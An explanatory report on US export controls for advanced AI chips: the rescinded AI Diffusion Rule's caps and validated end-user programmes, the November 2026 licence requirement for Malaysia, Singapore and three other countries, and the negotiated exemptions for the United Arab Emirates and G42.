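The cap would have allowed the same number of H200s. The Malaysian cloud company's order for 10,000 would have used just over a fifth of Malaysia's cap, so five such orders would have slightly exceeded the country's three-year limit.

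The cap did not cover every chip, because buyers in the middle tier had several other routes.

| Route | Limit | H100 equivalent | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | About 1,700 | The seller ships directly and notifies BIS |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–2027 | About 49,900 | BIS approves until the country reaches its cap |
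| Licence after government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | Up to about 99,700 | The country's government commits itself to protecting the chips |
| National validated end-user | 633 million TPP per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to about 320,000 | The company passes a security review |
| Universal validated end-user | 7 percent of the company's own computing power in any one middle-tier country | Depends on the company's size | The company has its headquarters in the top tier and passes a security review |

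#### Trusted companies

The two kinds of validated end-user replaced the single data-centre programme of 2024. A national validated end-user could have its headquarters anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and received an allowance for each country where it built. Chips bought under this allowance did not count towards the country's cap, and several such companies could operate in the same country. By 2027 one validated company could therefore have held more than six times as many chips in Malaysia as all ordinary licence-holders there combined. BIS set the country cap low partly to encourage companies to accept its security conditions.

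BIS set these allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought necessary to train the most advanced models. The allowance for early 2026 was 1.9 billion TPP, or about 120,000 H100s, which implies that BIS expected frontier training in early 2025 to need a cluster of roughly that size. The schedule was meant to keep a lead in computing power, even over friendly countries. A trusted Indian or Emirati company could train a very capable model, but about a year after the leaders.

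A universal validated end-user needed only one approval to build data centres anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. It could place no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. A company based in the United States also had to keep at least half of its computing power there. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with at most 70,000 in a single country such as Malaysia. It would have had to build in at least four middle-tier countries to reach 250,000.

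Because these limits were percentages, the allowance grew with the company, while a national validated end-user had a fixed one. Universal status therefore suited the largest cloud companies. A smaller one with 100,000 H100s could have placed only 7,000 in Malaysia.

Applicants for either status had to accept security guidelines and be reviewed by several departments. They had to disclose business relationships, such as direct sales or contracts, with government or military bodies in D:5 countries and Macau. A universal validated end-user had to tell BIS about a new data centre 180 days before chips went there. BIS would publish approved companies' names in the regulations so that suppliers could check them, much as it did in July 2026 with its list of exempt recipients in the Emirates.

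#### Controlling the trained model

Limits on clusters would have achieved less if a company could train a model in Texas and copy it to a country where it could not have built the cluster. BIS therefore also controlled the unpublished weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It reviewed applications to send weights outside the top tier with a presumption of denial, but companies based in the top tier could store their own weights in most countries if they met security conditions.

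Published, or "open", model weights remained uncontrolled. So did closed models less capable than the best open one, since an adversary could download the open model instead. Users abroad could still use American models over the internet. BIS judged that open models lagged behind closed ones at the time and that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks, and said it would watch for changes.

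#### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

Under the Diffusion Rule, every large sale outside the top tier would have produced a licence application, a certificate or a validated company's record, giving BIS information that it still lacks. The worldwide requirement would also have removed the advantage of setting up in a lightly controlled country, because Singapore, Malaysia and the Emirates all had the same cap. Because the rule treated quantity as the risk, BIS could have left small buyers alone and concentrated on clusters that might train frontier models.

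The small-order exception was one weak point. Its limit applied to each buyer, so ten companies with no visible connection could together have bought about 17,000 H100s a year without a licence. BIS required each buyer to certify its total purchases from all sellers, but a buyer set up to smuggle chips would lie. Another weakness was that chips a buyer had lost, resold or moved no longer counted towards the country's cap. This was reasonable for broken hardware, but it meant that a stolen shipment would make room for a replacement. BIS also contradicted itself on the cap, describing a single limit for 2025 to 2027 but saying elsewhere that it would measure progress by the licences issued in a given calendar year.

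The design also required exporters to gather a lot of information. Before selling to a Polish company, a supplier had to know where the buyer's ultimate parent was based, what the buyer had already received that year and whether it held validated status. For a large order, the supplier also had to know how much of Poland's cap remained.

The strongest objections were to the ranking of countries. Companies protested, as did governments whose firms would have faced caps that did not apply to neighbours or competitors. The Trump administration's reasons for abandoning the rule matched these complaints. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) lists the reasons as harm to innovation, excessive complexity and damage to American diplomacy. Because BIS never enforced the rule, there is no record of whether the caps would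 have worked or whether middle-tier governments would have turned to Chinese suppliers.

### A suspended rule that stayed on the books

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the compliance duties were due to begin, BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, although some law firms described the announcement as a formal rescission. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that BIS left its older controls in place, including the licence requirements for most of the Middle East and for Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide.

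At the same time, BIS warned cloud companies that it would treat the supply of advanced chips to a data centre that trains AI models for companies based in China as a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses. A foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List if the model might support those uses. The warning did not impose a general licence requirement on renting chips to Chinese customers.

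The suspension unintentionally gave exporters reason to ask whether they still needed a licence to sell H100s to a Chinese group's subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. The headquarters rule of 2023 was originally a separate provision among the controls on end users. In January 2025 BIS moved the part covering the most powerful chips into the Diffusion Rule's new worldwide licence requirement, which it stopped enforcing four months later.

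On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that its licence requirements for advanced chips extend to companies headquartered in Macau or in Group D:5 countries, which include China. It said the requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies was older than the Diffusion Rule, so its decision not to enforce that rule applied only to other buyers. It also said that "until further notice" genuine data-centre operators otherwise in compliance did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) traces the ambiguity about who needed a licence to the rollback of the Diffusion Rule. BIS could have avoided it by restoring the 2023 text when it suspended the rule.

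Singapore and Malaysia still had no licence requirement of their own, and data centres there multiplied. Head Topics connects their growth with the period between the suspension and the November 2026 rule, when Chinese companies could rent computing power in Singapore to train and run models. The suspension preserved an option that already existed, because no licence requirement for ordinary buyers in either country had ever been enforced.

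Officials had seen the problem earlier. In July 2025, The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand* reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commerce Department had drafted restrictions on AI chip exports to both countries, with temporary relief for companies headquartered in the United States. BIS did not issue a rule until 16 months later.

That rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the country tiers, the caps, the control on model weights and the exceptions for top-tier buyers and small orders. It also ended the data-centre validated end-user programme, including the 2024 version. BIS kept an exception that the Diffusion Rule had introduced to protect supply chains, which covers private companies that need chips to develop, make or store computing hardware.

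### Five more countries, and an exclusion for American companies

Instead of requiring licences worldwide, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the existing list of countries covered by the licence requirement. The requirement applies to shipments to these countries and transfers within them, so one Singaporean company needs a licence to sell its H100s to another. The Secretary of Commerce may add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

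The five countries do not get the presumption of approval that most D:1 and D:4 countries do. Katten explains that BIS reviews their applications case by case and considers each country's export controls and its cooperation with American officials. The prospects of the Malaysian company's order for 10,000 H200s would therefore depend partly on how well Malaysia polices smuggling. In 2022, BIS first made a company's access depend on its government's cooperation. It can now also punish governments that tolerate evasion, and The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce named import restrictions and Entity List designations as possible responses.

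Exporters do not need a licence when the recipient has an American headquarters or parent, but they must file a monthly report with BIS by the first business day of the month after each transaction. BIS therefore learns what American companies are installing in Johor or Bangkok only after the chips have left the seller.

The exclusion depends on nationality alone. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Japanese cloud company could have become a universal validated end-user on the same terms as an American one, except that only the American company would have had to keep half its computing power in the United States. Under the November rule, the Japanese company needs a licence for its Malaysian data centre, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. Head Topics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* describes the result as a two-tier market in Singapore that favours American cloud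 companies.

American companies can be treated differently because American investigators and courts can easily reach their headquarters, and because they have more to lose from a violation. The exclusion also helps keep other countries on American cloud services as well as American chips. A company's nationality is a much weaker guide to who ends up using the hardware, since ByteDance was already a large customer of American cloud companies by early 2025. BIS covers this gap through a separate control on data centres with large Chinese customers, which WilmerHale notes has no exception for American operators.

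A longer country list can also push smuggling into countries that are not on it, where ordinary buyers need no licence and a company can buy chips to send to China, as Chinese buyers did after 2022. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and large Nvidia customer, for example, operates across borders through subsidiaries in Thailand and Malaysia. Authorities have investigated for more than two years whether it diverted chips to China. In the week after BIS issued the November rule, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and those subsidiaries. The blacklisting targets companies suspected of diversion, whereas the country requirement also burdens every other buyer in those countries.

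Official sales figures can mislead a regulator about where chips are. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's reported revenue from chip sales, but only 1 percent of the chips are used there, according to 2025 statistics in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the great majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. He expected the effect on that trade to be manageable and was more worried about chips for local companies and data centres. He said the government tracks how those chips are used.

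The affected governments avoided open opposition. Singapore said in a statement that it did not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws (quoted in Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Wong offered to help American officials carry out checks.

Malaysia also promised to comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government will notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicates its requirements. Data centres and cloud services made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites an estimate by the Malaysian bank CIMB that the rule could reduce economic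 growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027 in a worst case, where data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction.

The exclusion of American companies from the licence requirement may reduce its effect on Malaysia. Amir Hamzah Azizan, Malaysia's second finance minister, said that Western companies generally dominate the country's largest cloud operations and mostly use the capacity themselves. If so, the requirement will fall mainly on Malaysian and other non-American operators, which BIS is least able to monitor without it.

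Singapore is seeking similar relief for its own companies. The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* reports that Singapore's ministries were exploring with American officials how to "facilitate trusted access" for these companies. On 17 November 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements.

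## Negotiating access: the United States and the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates came under the licence requirement in November 2023. In July 2026, more than two and a half years later, BIS exempted its government and two of its AI companies. Singapore began asking Washington for similar "trusted access" for its own companies after the UAE had won these exemptions.

The Emirates wanted chips to build an economy less dependent on oil, and they could offer money and electricity. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) explains that new data centres in the United States can wait years for power, while Emirati state-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. Washington's first concern was China, but under President Trump it also wanted Emirati investment and a large foreign market for American cloud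 services.

### Leaving Chinese suppliers

Most of the bargaining concerned G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and its president's brother. G42 had done business with Chinese technology companies, and American officials feared that China could get advanced American technology through it. Middle East AI News reported in *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* that the company announced in late 2023 that it was cutting those ties, selling its Chinese investments and replacing Chinese technology.

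In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would buy a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. The deal gave the US government an American company that could observe G42 from the inside and had a great deal to lose if chips went missing.

The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, it is a contract between the companies, though both governments helped to shape it. Microsoft later said that it binds both sides to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks. Microsoft consulted Republicans and Democrats in Congress on the draft and changed it in response.

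Microsoft gained the more obvious benefit at first. It was one of the few companies to obtain licences for the Emirates under President Biden, and by November 2025 it had used them to install the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there. The A100 is an older chip with a TPP of about 5,000, so the total equals roughly 6,800 H100s by that measure. In September 2024 the Biden administration named the Emirates a Major Defense Partner, a status that only India shares. The status did not ease chip exports at the time, but Emirati officials used it in their argument two years later.

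### The May 2025 framework

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS said it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a data-centre campus during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The campus would have exceeded the rule's country cap.

The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, the largest outside the United States. G42 would build it and American companies would operate the data centres. The computing power would go only to large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the two governments would work together to check customers. Abu Dhabi would get the buildings and an AI industry around them, but American companies would decide who used most of the chips.

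In return, the Emirates promised to "invest in, build, or finance" data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as their own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). This responded to critics who did not want so much advanced computing power abroad. However, an Emirati fund could apparently satisfy the wording by buying into an American project that would have gone ahead anyway, in which case the promise would add nothing.

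The Emirates also promised to bring their national-security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, called the resulting system a "Regulated Technology Environment" (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025). Approved Emirati organisations would follow physical and cybersecurity rules, undergo regular audits and accept oversight by both governments.

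The White House presented the AI agreement as support for a larger pledge from March 2025, under which the Emirates would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, or $140 billion a year. By White House figures, Emirati direct investment in the United States stood at $35 billion in 2023, so the pledge would require four times that amount every year. The pledge covers energy, biotechnology and manufacturing as well as AI, which makes it hard to say how much of it Washington received in exchange for chips.

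Estimates of the number of chips varied just as widely. The National (2025) reported a calculation by Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, that 5 GW could support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips. EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business news service, cites reports that the Emirates might receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until 2027, a fifth of them for G42. By comparison, the Diffusion Rule's cap on ordinary licences came to about 50,000 H100s per country over three years.

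The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), on the Emirati president's website, gave 2026 as the expected opening date for the cluster's first 200 megawatts (MW). The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* reported that this first phase would probably hold 100,000 Nvidia chips. At Heim's ratio of chips to power, that many chips would use all 200 MW, leaving the other 800 MW unused.

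### Licences and deliveries

The framework did not authorise exports, so American suppliers still had to apply for licences. The first took months of further negotiation. Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* relays a Bloomberg report that BIS approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips after pressure from Nvidia. The first approvals under the framework did not include G42, the company at the centre of the plan.

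Microsoft received licences in September 2025 for the equivalent of 60,400 A100s. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reported this as more than 60,000 chips. But the shipments were of GB300s, a much newer model with several times the computing power of an A100, so the number of chips would be far smaller.

The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about a third of the annual share mentioned in earlier reports. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) dates the announcement to 19 November.

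The statement attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the approval but did not mention investment. The public record therefore links Emirati money to the framework but does not show whether officials withheld particular licences until the money arrived. The link became more explicit in July 2026, when BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) noted that the Emirates had reaffirmed their promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure.

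On 8 May 2026 Al Otaiba announced that a first batch of chips had reached the Emirates. Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) quotes him as saying "We are not hedging" in a speech. He did not say how many chips had arrived or who had received them.

| | Announced or reported | Licensed | Delivered or running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Biden-era licences | | At least 21,500 A100 equivalents | 21,500 A100 equivalents by November 2025 |
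| Microsoft, September 2025 | | 60,400 A100 equivalents, as GB300s | No figure in Microsoft's announcement |
| All buyers under the framework | Up to 500,000 chips a year until 2027 | Several billion dollars' worth by autumn 2025, then G42's | A first batch by May 2026, size not given |
| G42 | About 100,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Possibly part of the May 2026 batch |
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | | First 200 MW still awaited in late October 2026 |

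The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* claims that 500 MW will come online in 2026, but The National and the Emirati president's website both give 200 MW. The National adds that everything beyond the 1 GW first phase is still only planned. If the full campus ever ran at capacity, it would use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now.

### The war with Iran

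The Emirates could still lose access to chips through decisions on individual licences, and G42's licence covered only a fixed quantity. Their position changed because of a war that Emirati officials had lobbied Washington not to start. The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. After Iranian drones hit the Emirates in retaliation, the country joined the fighting.

*U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that the Emirates carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Emirati officials then went directly to the White House to ask for a better export status, citing India, whose trade privileges had improved after it became a Major Defense Partner in 2016. They had been asking for chips since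 the Biden administration, but the war made American officials more receptive. One American official told the newspaper that the fighting had shown the Emirates were a reliable ally.

BIS changed the Emirates' status on 10 July and gave its reasons in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, the Emirates' "key role" in Epic Fury, and the 2024 defence partnership. It also called the country the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and put Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, nearly thirty times the White House's figure for 2023. The larger figure probably includes shares and bonds, which statistics on direct investment normally leave out.

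Those reasons explain why Washington wanted to reward the Emirates, but they do not show that chips will be safe there. On that question, BIS relied on the Emirates' system of trade controls, which it called a regional leader, and on the American export control officer stationed in the country, who works with local authorities against smuggling networks. Varghese reports in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* that an Emirati minister, Saeed Al Hajeri, saw the decision as recognition of that system.

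According to *US makes it easier to export certain military items* (2026), a Reuters report in Gulf Times, the Emirates are the only member of Country Group A:5 outside the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate export controls. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute told the Wall Street Journal that being a good partner against Iran did not prove the Emirates could keep a data centre secure. Support in a war may indicate a government's intentions towards Washington, but diversion usually depends on what individual companies and traders do.

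The war also made the campus more dangerous. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March, and an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target in April. The National cites a Reuters report from September that the Emirates were redesigning the 5 GW campus as a network of smaller sites, with underground facilities and air defences. That would cost more, and splitting up a cluster can slow the training of large models. The attacks threaten the Emirates' main selling point, which was that they could supply power quickly and cheaply. They do not threaten American controls in the way smuggling does, because they do not give Iran usable chips.

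Under the July rule, the exemptions for G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, lapse in April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS renews their approval. People familiar with the talks told the Wall Street Journal that Emirati officials had indicated G42 would become an American company with mostly American owners. G42 has been less definite in public. It told EnterpriseAM that it already had "substantial ties to the United States" and would not comment further on corporate questions.

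The Emirates have some leverage in negotiating access to chips. G42's investors include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, which both have influence in Washington and would lose money if G42's chip supply stopped. Emirati funds also hold stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

### Saudi Arabia's narrower deal

Saudi Arabia started from almost the same position as the UAE. On the day BIS approved G42's purchase, it approved an identical one for Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) notes that the announcement coincided with a visit to the United States by the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. Saudi Arabia had also promised investments worth $600 billion, by the White House's count in May 2025. *US Authorizes Chips for the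 UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026), a Middle East Institute memo, treats the two approvals as parts of one policy of "Compute Diplomacy".

Eight months later the Emirates had a standing exemption and Humain still had a licence. June Park, a political economist whom EnterpriseAM interviewed, attributes part of the difference to defence, since Saudi Arabia holds the more common status of Major Non-NATO Ally. She also thinks the American export control officer may make Emirati compliance easier for Washington to judge. It is unclear whether Humain has a similar arrangement.

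The July rule suggests that the Emirates' defence partnership and shared war with the United States counted for more than ties to China, which matter less than the story of G42 might suggest. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, but the Emirates also has ties to China, where its state funds, such as Mubadala, still invest. A government copying the Emirates could persuade its leading company to drop Chinese suppliers fairly quickly, but could less easily reproduce the defence partnership and shared war.

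### The conflict-of-interest charge

Critics of the deal offer another explanation, that Emirati money reached President Trump's family. Four days before his second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. The president's financial disclosures for 2025 show $263 million from the sale.

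In a separate transaction, MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investment fund, invested $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, a stablecoin issued by World Liberty. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed sum, in this case one dollar. The issuer usually invests the buyer's money in safe assets and keeps the interest, so a $2 billion order is valuable to a new issuer. In the July 2026 rule, BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers going to the Emirates, but gave no reason for singling out the fund.

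Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the arrangement a "corrupt deal", according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. She cited the World Liberty stake, the president's $263 million and reported concerns that sensitive technology could reach China. She wanted Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to testify. At a House hearing the following week, Democratic Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the deal "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme".

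The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Kessler told the House committee that he had not discussed chips for the Emirates with members of the Trump family or World Liberty executives, and called the change one of the administration's most significant achievements. Al Otaiba said the change built on decades of cooperation between the two countries. CNBC's report included no reply from MGX or World Liberty and noted that nothing in the rule shows that the payments influenced it.

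The payments came before the favourable decisions, but the Emirates could plausibly have gained a better status without any payment. The Biden administration had licensed Microsoft's chips and granted the defence partnership before Tahnoon bought his stake, and the war gave officials a separate reason to reward the country in 2026. These facts do less to explain the promise to MGX, an investment fund that was not on the list of exempt companies.

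Kessler's denial also leaves open the possibility that officials knew about the investments without discussing them with the family. BIS issued the rule without inviting public comment, as American export-control law allows, so the agency did not have to answer questions about the MGX sentence before the rule took effect. Testimony or internal records about who asked for that sentence would be better evidence than the order of events. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Democratic lawmakers said they would investigate if they won control of Congress.

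## Writing a list of exempt companies: the July 2026 rule for the Emirates

In a rule issued on 10 July 2026, BIS moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, among Washington's closest partners, but withheld most of the benefits from Emirati companies. It still required a licence for AI chips unless it had approved both the final recipient and every end user. BIS names the approved recipients in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR, the approved-entity list, which matters far more to exporters of AI chips than the country group.

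### What changed for the whole country

Before July the Emirates were in Group B, which made exports there eligible for several licence exceptions. They were also in groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missile technology), which ruled out many of those exceptions. BIS gave the example of a drone subject to missile controls, which an American company could not send to an Emirati trade fair under the exception for temporary exports. BIS took the country out of both D groups, so the company can now send the drone if it meets the exception's conditions. Steptoe, an American law firm, says Americans may also now service, finance and ship goods for certain Emirati missile and drone projects without a licence.

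The exception for cybersecurity products, which include intrusion software and surveillance tools, excludes government users in any D-group country. Now that the Emirates has left those groups, its government agencies appear to qualify, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026). This consequence drew little attention, and BIS mentioned only that "additional provisions" of the exception would become available.

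The rule widened the exceptions but left the underlying licence requirements in place. BIS expected it to save exporters about 50 licence applications a year, which it valued at 25 hours of work and $950. One application for AI chips can cover tens of thousands of processors, so the estimate doesn't show how much computing power can now be exported without a licence.

Membership of A:5 normally gives a country access to the licence exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers many military items, satellites and advanced industrial goods. For the Emirates alone, BIS also requires the final recipient and all end users to appear on the approved-entity list with STA beside their names. Squire Patton Boggs says this replaces BIS's usual trust in A:5 governments with vetting of particular companies. Morgan Lewis expects the arrangement to become the template for other Gulf countries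 (*BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026), but Squire Patton Boggs says the rule doesn't indicate whether BIS will repeat it.

### Putting the chip licence back

Taking the Emirates out of D:4 removed BIS's only basis for enforcing the country-based licence requirement there. If BIS had added no other provisions, almost any Emirati buyer could have ordered H200s without a licence.

BIS rewrote the regulation for the less powerful chips in 3A090.b, adding the Emirates by name and lifting the licence requirement where "the ultimate consignee and all end users are approved entities". It left the regulation unchanged for the more powerful chips in 3A090.a, including the H100 and H200. According to Covington, another law firm, the relevant paragraph still contained the suspended AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. In the preamble, the explanation before a rule's legal text,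 BIS announced it would enforce this requirement for the Emirates except where the recipients were on the list.

The exemption for the chips that mattered most therefore depended on the preamble and the wording of the list. Covington concluded that BIS would apparently use the same test for both classes of chip. BIS appears to have closed the gap in November 2026, when, according to Holland & Knight, it removed the worldwide requirement and added a specific one for the Emirates to the regulations, with an exception for approved recipients.

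How far the exemption reaches depends on two definitions in the EAR. The ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives the goods, and an end user is a person abroad who receives and ultimately uses them. Neither term covers a forwarding agent or other intermediary, so a freight company or reseller can handle an exempt shipment without being on the list.

### Who is on the list

| Recipient in the Emirates | AI chips | STA | Expiry |
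|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | None |
| MGX | Licence, with a promise of favourable review | No | Not applicable |
| Everyone else | Licence, with a presumption of approval since November 2026 | No | Not applicable |

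The Emirati armed forces can buy H200s without a licence, but an ordinary Emirati bank cannot. BIS excluded state-owned corporations and the contractors and grantees of government agencies from the exemption. This matters because the state owns or backs many of the country's largest companies, and Latham & Watkins warns exporters not to assume that the government's approval covers these companies.

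BIS approved G42 and Core42 for chips only. The American companies' approvals cover their subsidiaries, but G42's covers only the parent and one named subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology. Another G42 subsidiary would apparently need its own entry or a licence.

BIS also left the two companies' addresses blank. A note allows exporters to deliver to any of a company's addresses in the Emirates, but it refers only to goods sent under STA, which neither company can use. BIS presumably meant the note to cover chips as well. The 2024 data-centre programme, by contrast, tied each approval to an address.

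The eight American companies received the widest approval, with no end date. BIS said STA would let them bring in security equipment for their data centres, such as thermal imaging cameras. All three companies behind Stargate UAE (OpenAI, Oracle and G42) can therefore receive chips without a licence, though G42's approval will expire unless BIS extends it.

American companies are exempt in the five countries that BIS added to its controls in November, but in the Emirates they must also be on the list. An American company outside the eight, such as Anthropic, has to apply for a place. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the monthly reports for the five countries must give the product, quantity, computing performance and buyer's ultimate parent. The July rule created no such report for the Emirates, so BIS would receive a count of the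 H200s that Amazon installs in Malaysia but not of those it installs in Abu Dhabi.

STA also affects investment in the United States. Foreign buyers must notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, before some purchases of stakes in companies that make sensitive technology. Morgan Lewis explains that an investor eligible to receive the technology under STA does not have to give this notice. This appears to apply to the Emirati government but not to G42 or Core42, because BIS withheld STA from them.

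### How a company applies

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. Exporters normally use this procedure to ask whether a transaction needs a licence or is likely to get one, and BIS adapted it for the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser, and can approve the company for AI chips, for STA or for both. BIS then has five days to tell the company and, if it is approved, starts the process of adding its name.

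Neither Defense nor Energy has a formal role, although both can review an ordinary licence application. A company can therefore get permission to receive any number of chips through a quicker procedure, involving fewer departments, than a supplier needs to sell it one shipment. That speed isn't guaranteed, because the rule sets no penalty for missing the 30-day limit and no deadline for publishing the new name. The rule also has no counterpart to the letter of intent to deny.

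BIS has given applicants little guidance on what it wants to see. In the preamble, it promised to assess requests for STA case by case, considering national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", but it stated no criteria for requests to receive chips. Latham & Watkins treats the criteria as applying to both and advises companies to describe their compliance programme, corporate structure and intended use of the goods. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process "newly-established, but undefined" and notes that the general rules on advisory opinions do not address requests of this kind.

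CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), a copy of the regulation checked on 26 August, still has only the original names. This is weak evidence of how strict BIS is, because a company that applied on the first day could have waited until 14 August for an answer and longer for publication.

### MGX and the unlisted majority

BIS's promise of favourable review for MGX appears only in the preamble. Morgan Lewis stresses that the promise does not authorise any shipment, so a supplier still needs a licence for each transaction. It covers applications "involving" MGX, which is broad enough to include applications for a data centre that MGX only finances, even if another company receives the chips. Latham & Watkins sees the promise as a sign that BIS may favour other Emirati companies through its review policy instead of the list.

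In July BIS did not say how it would review applications for other unlisted buyers. In November it adopted a presumption of approval for them, according to Legal 500. An Emirati cloud company without special status now has better prospects than a Malaysian one, whose supplier's application BIS reviews case by case. The presumption also makes the promise to MGX less valuable, since BIS now presumes approval for most applications for the Emirates. MGX might still gain in a borderline case, where BIS could cite the promise as a reason to approve.

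### What listed recipients and their suppliers must still do

The list removes only the licence requirement for sending chips to the Emirates. BIS wrote that approval "does not overcome" the licence requirements in Part 744 of the EAR, which depend on who receives an item and how they use it. Suppliers must therefore still make the usual checks, and the November control on renting to Chinese companies still applies.

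Morgan Lewis adds that General Prohibition 10, an EAR rule against dealing in goods connected with a violation, remains in force. A person can break it by dealing in such goods while aware of a high probability that someone has violated the regulations or is about to. For example, if a supplier learned that Core42 had probably resold some servers to an unlisted buyer without permission, it could not repair those servers, even though the original sale to Core42 was lawful.

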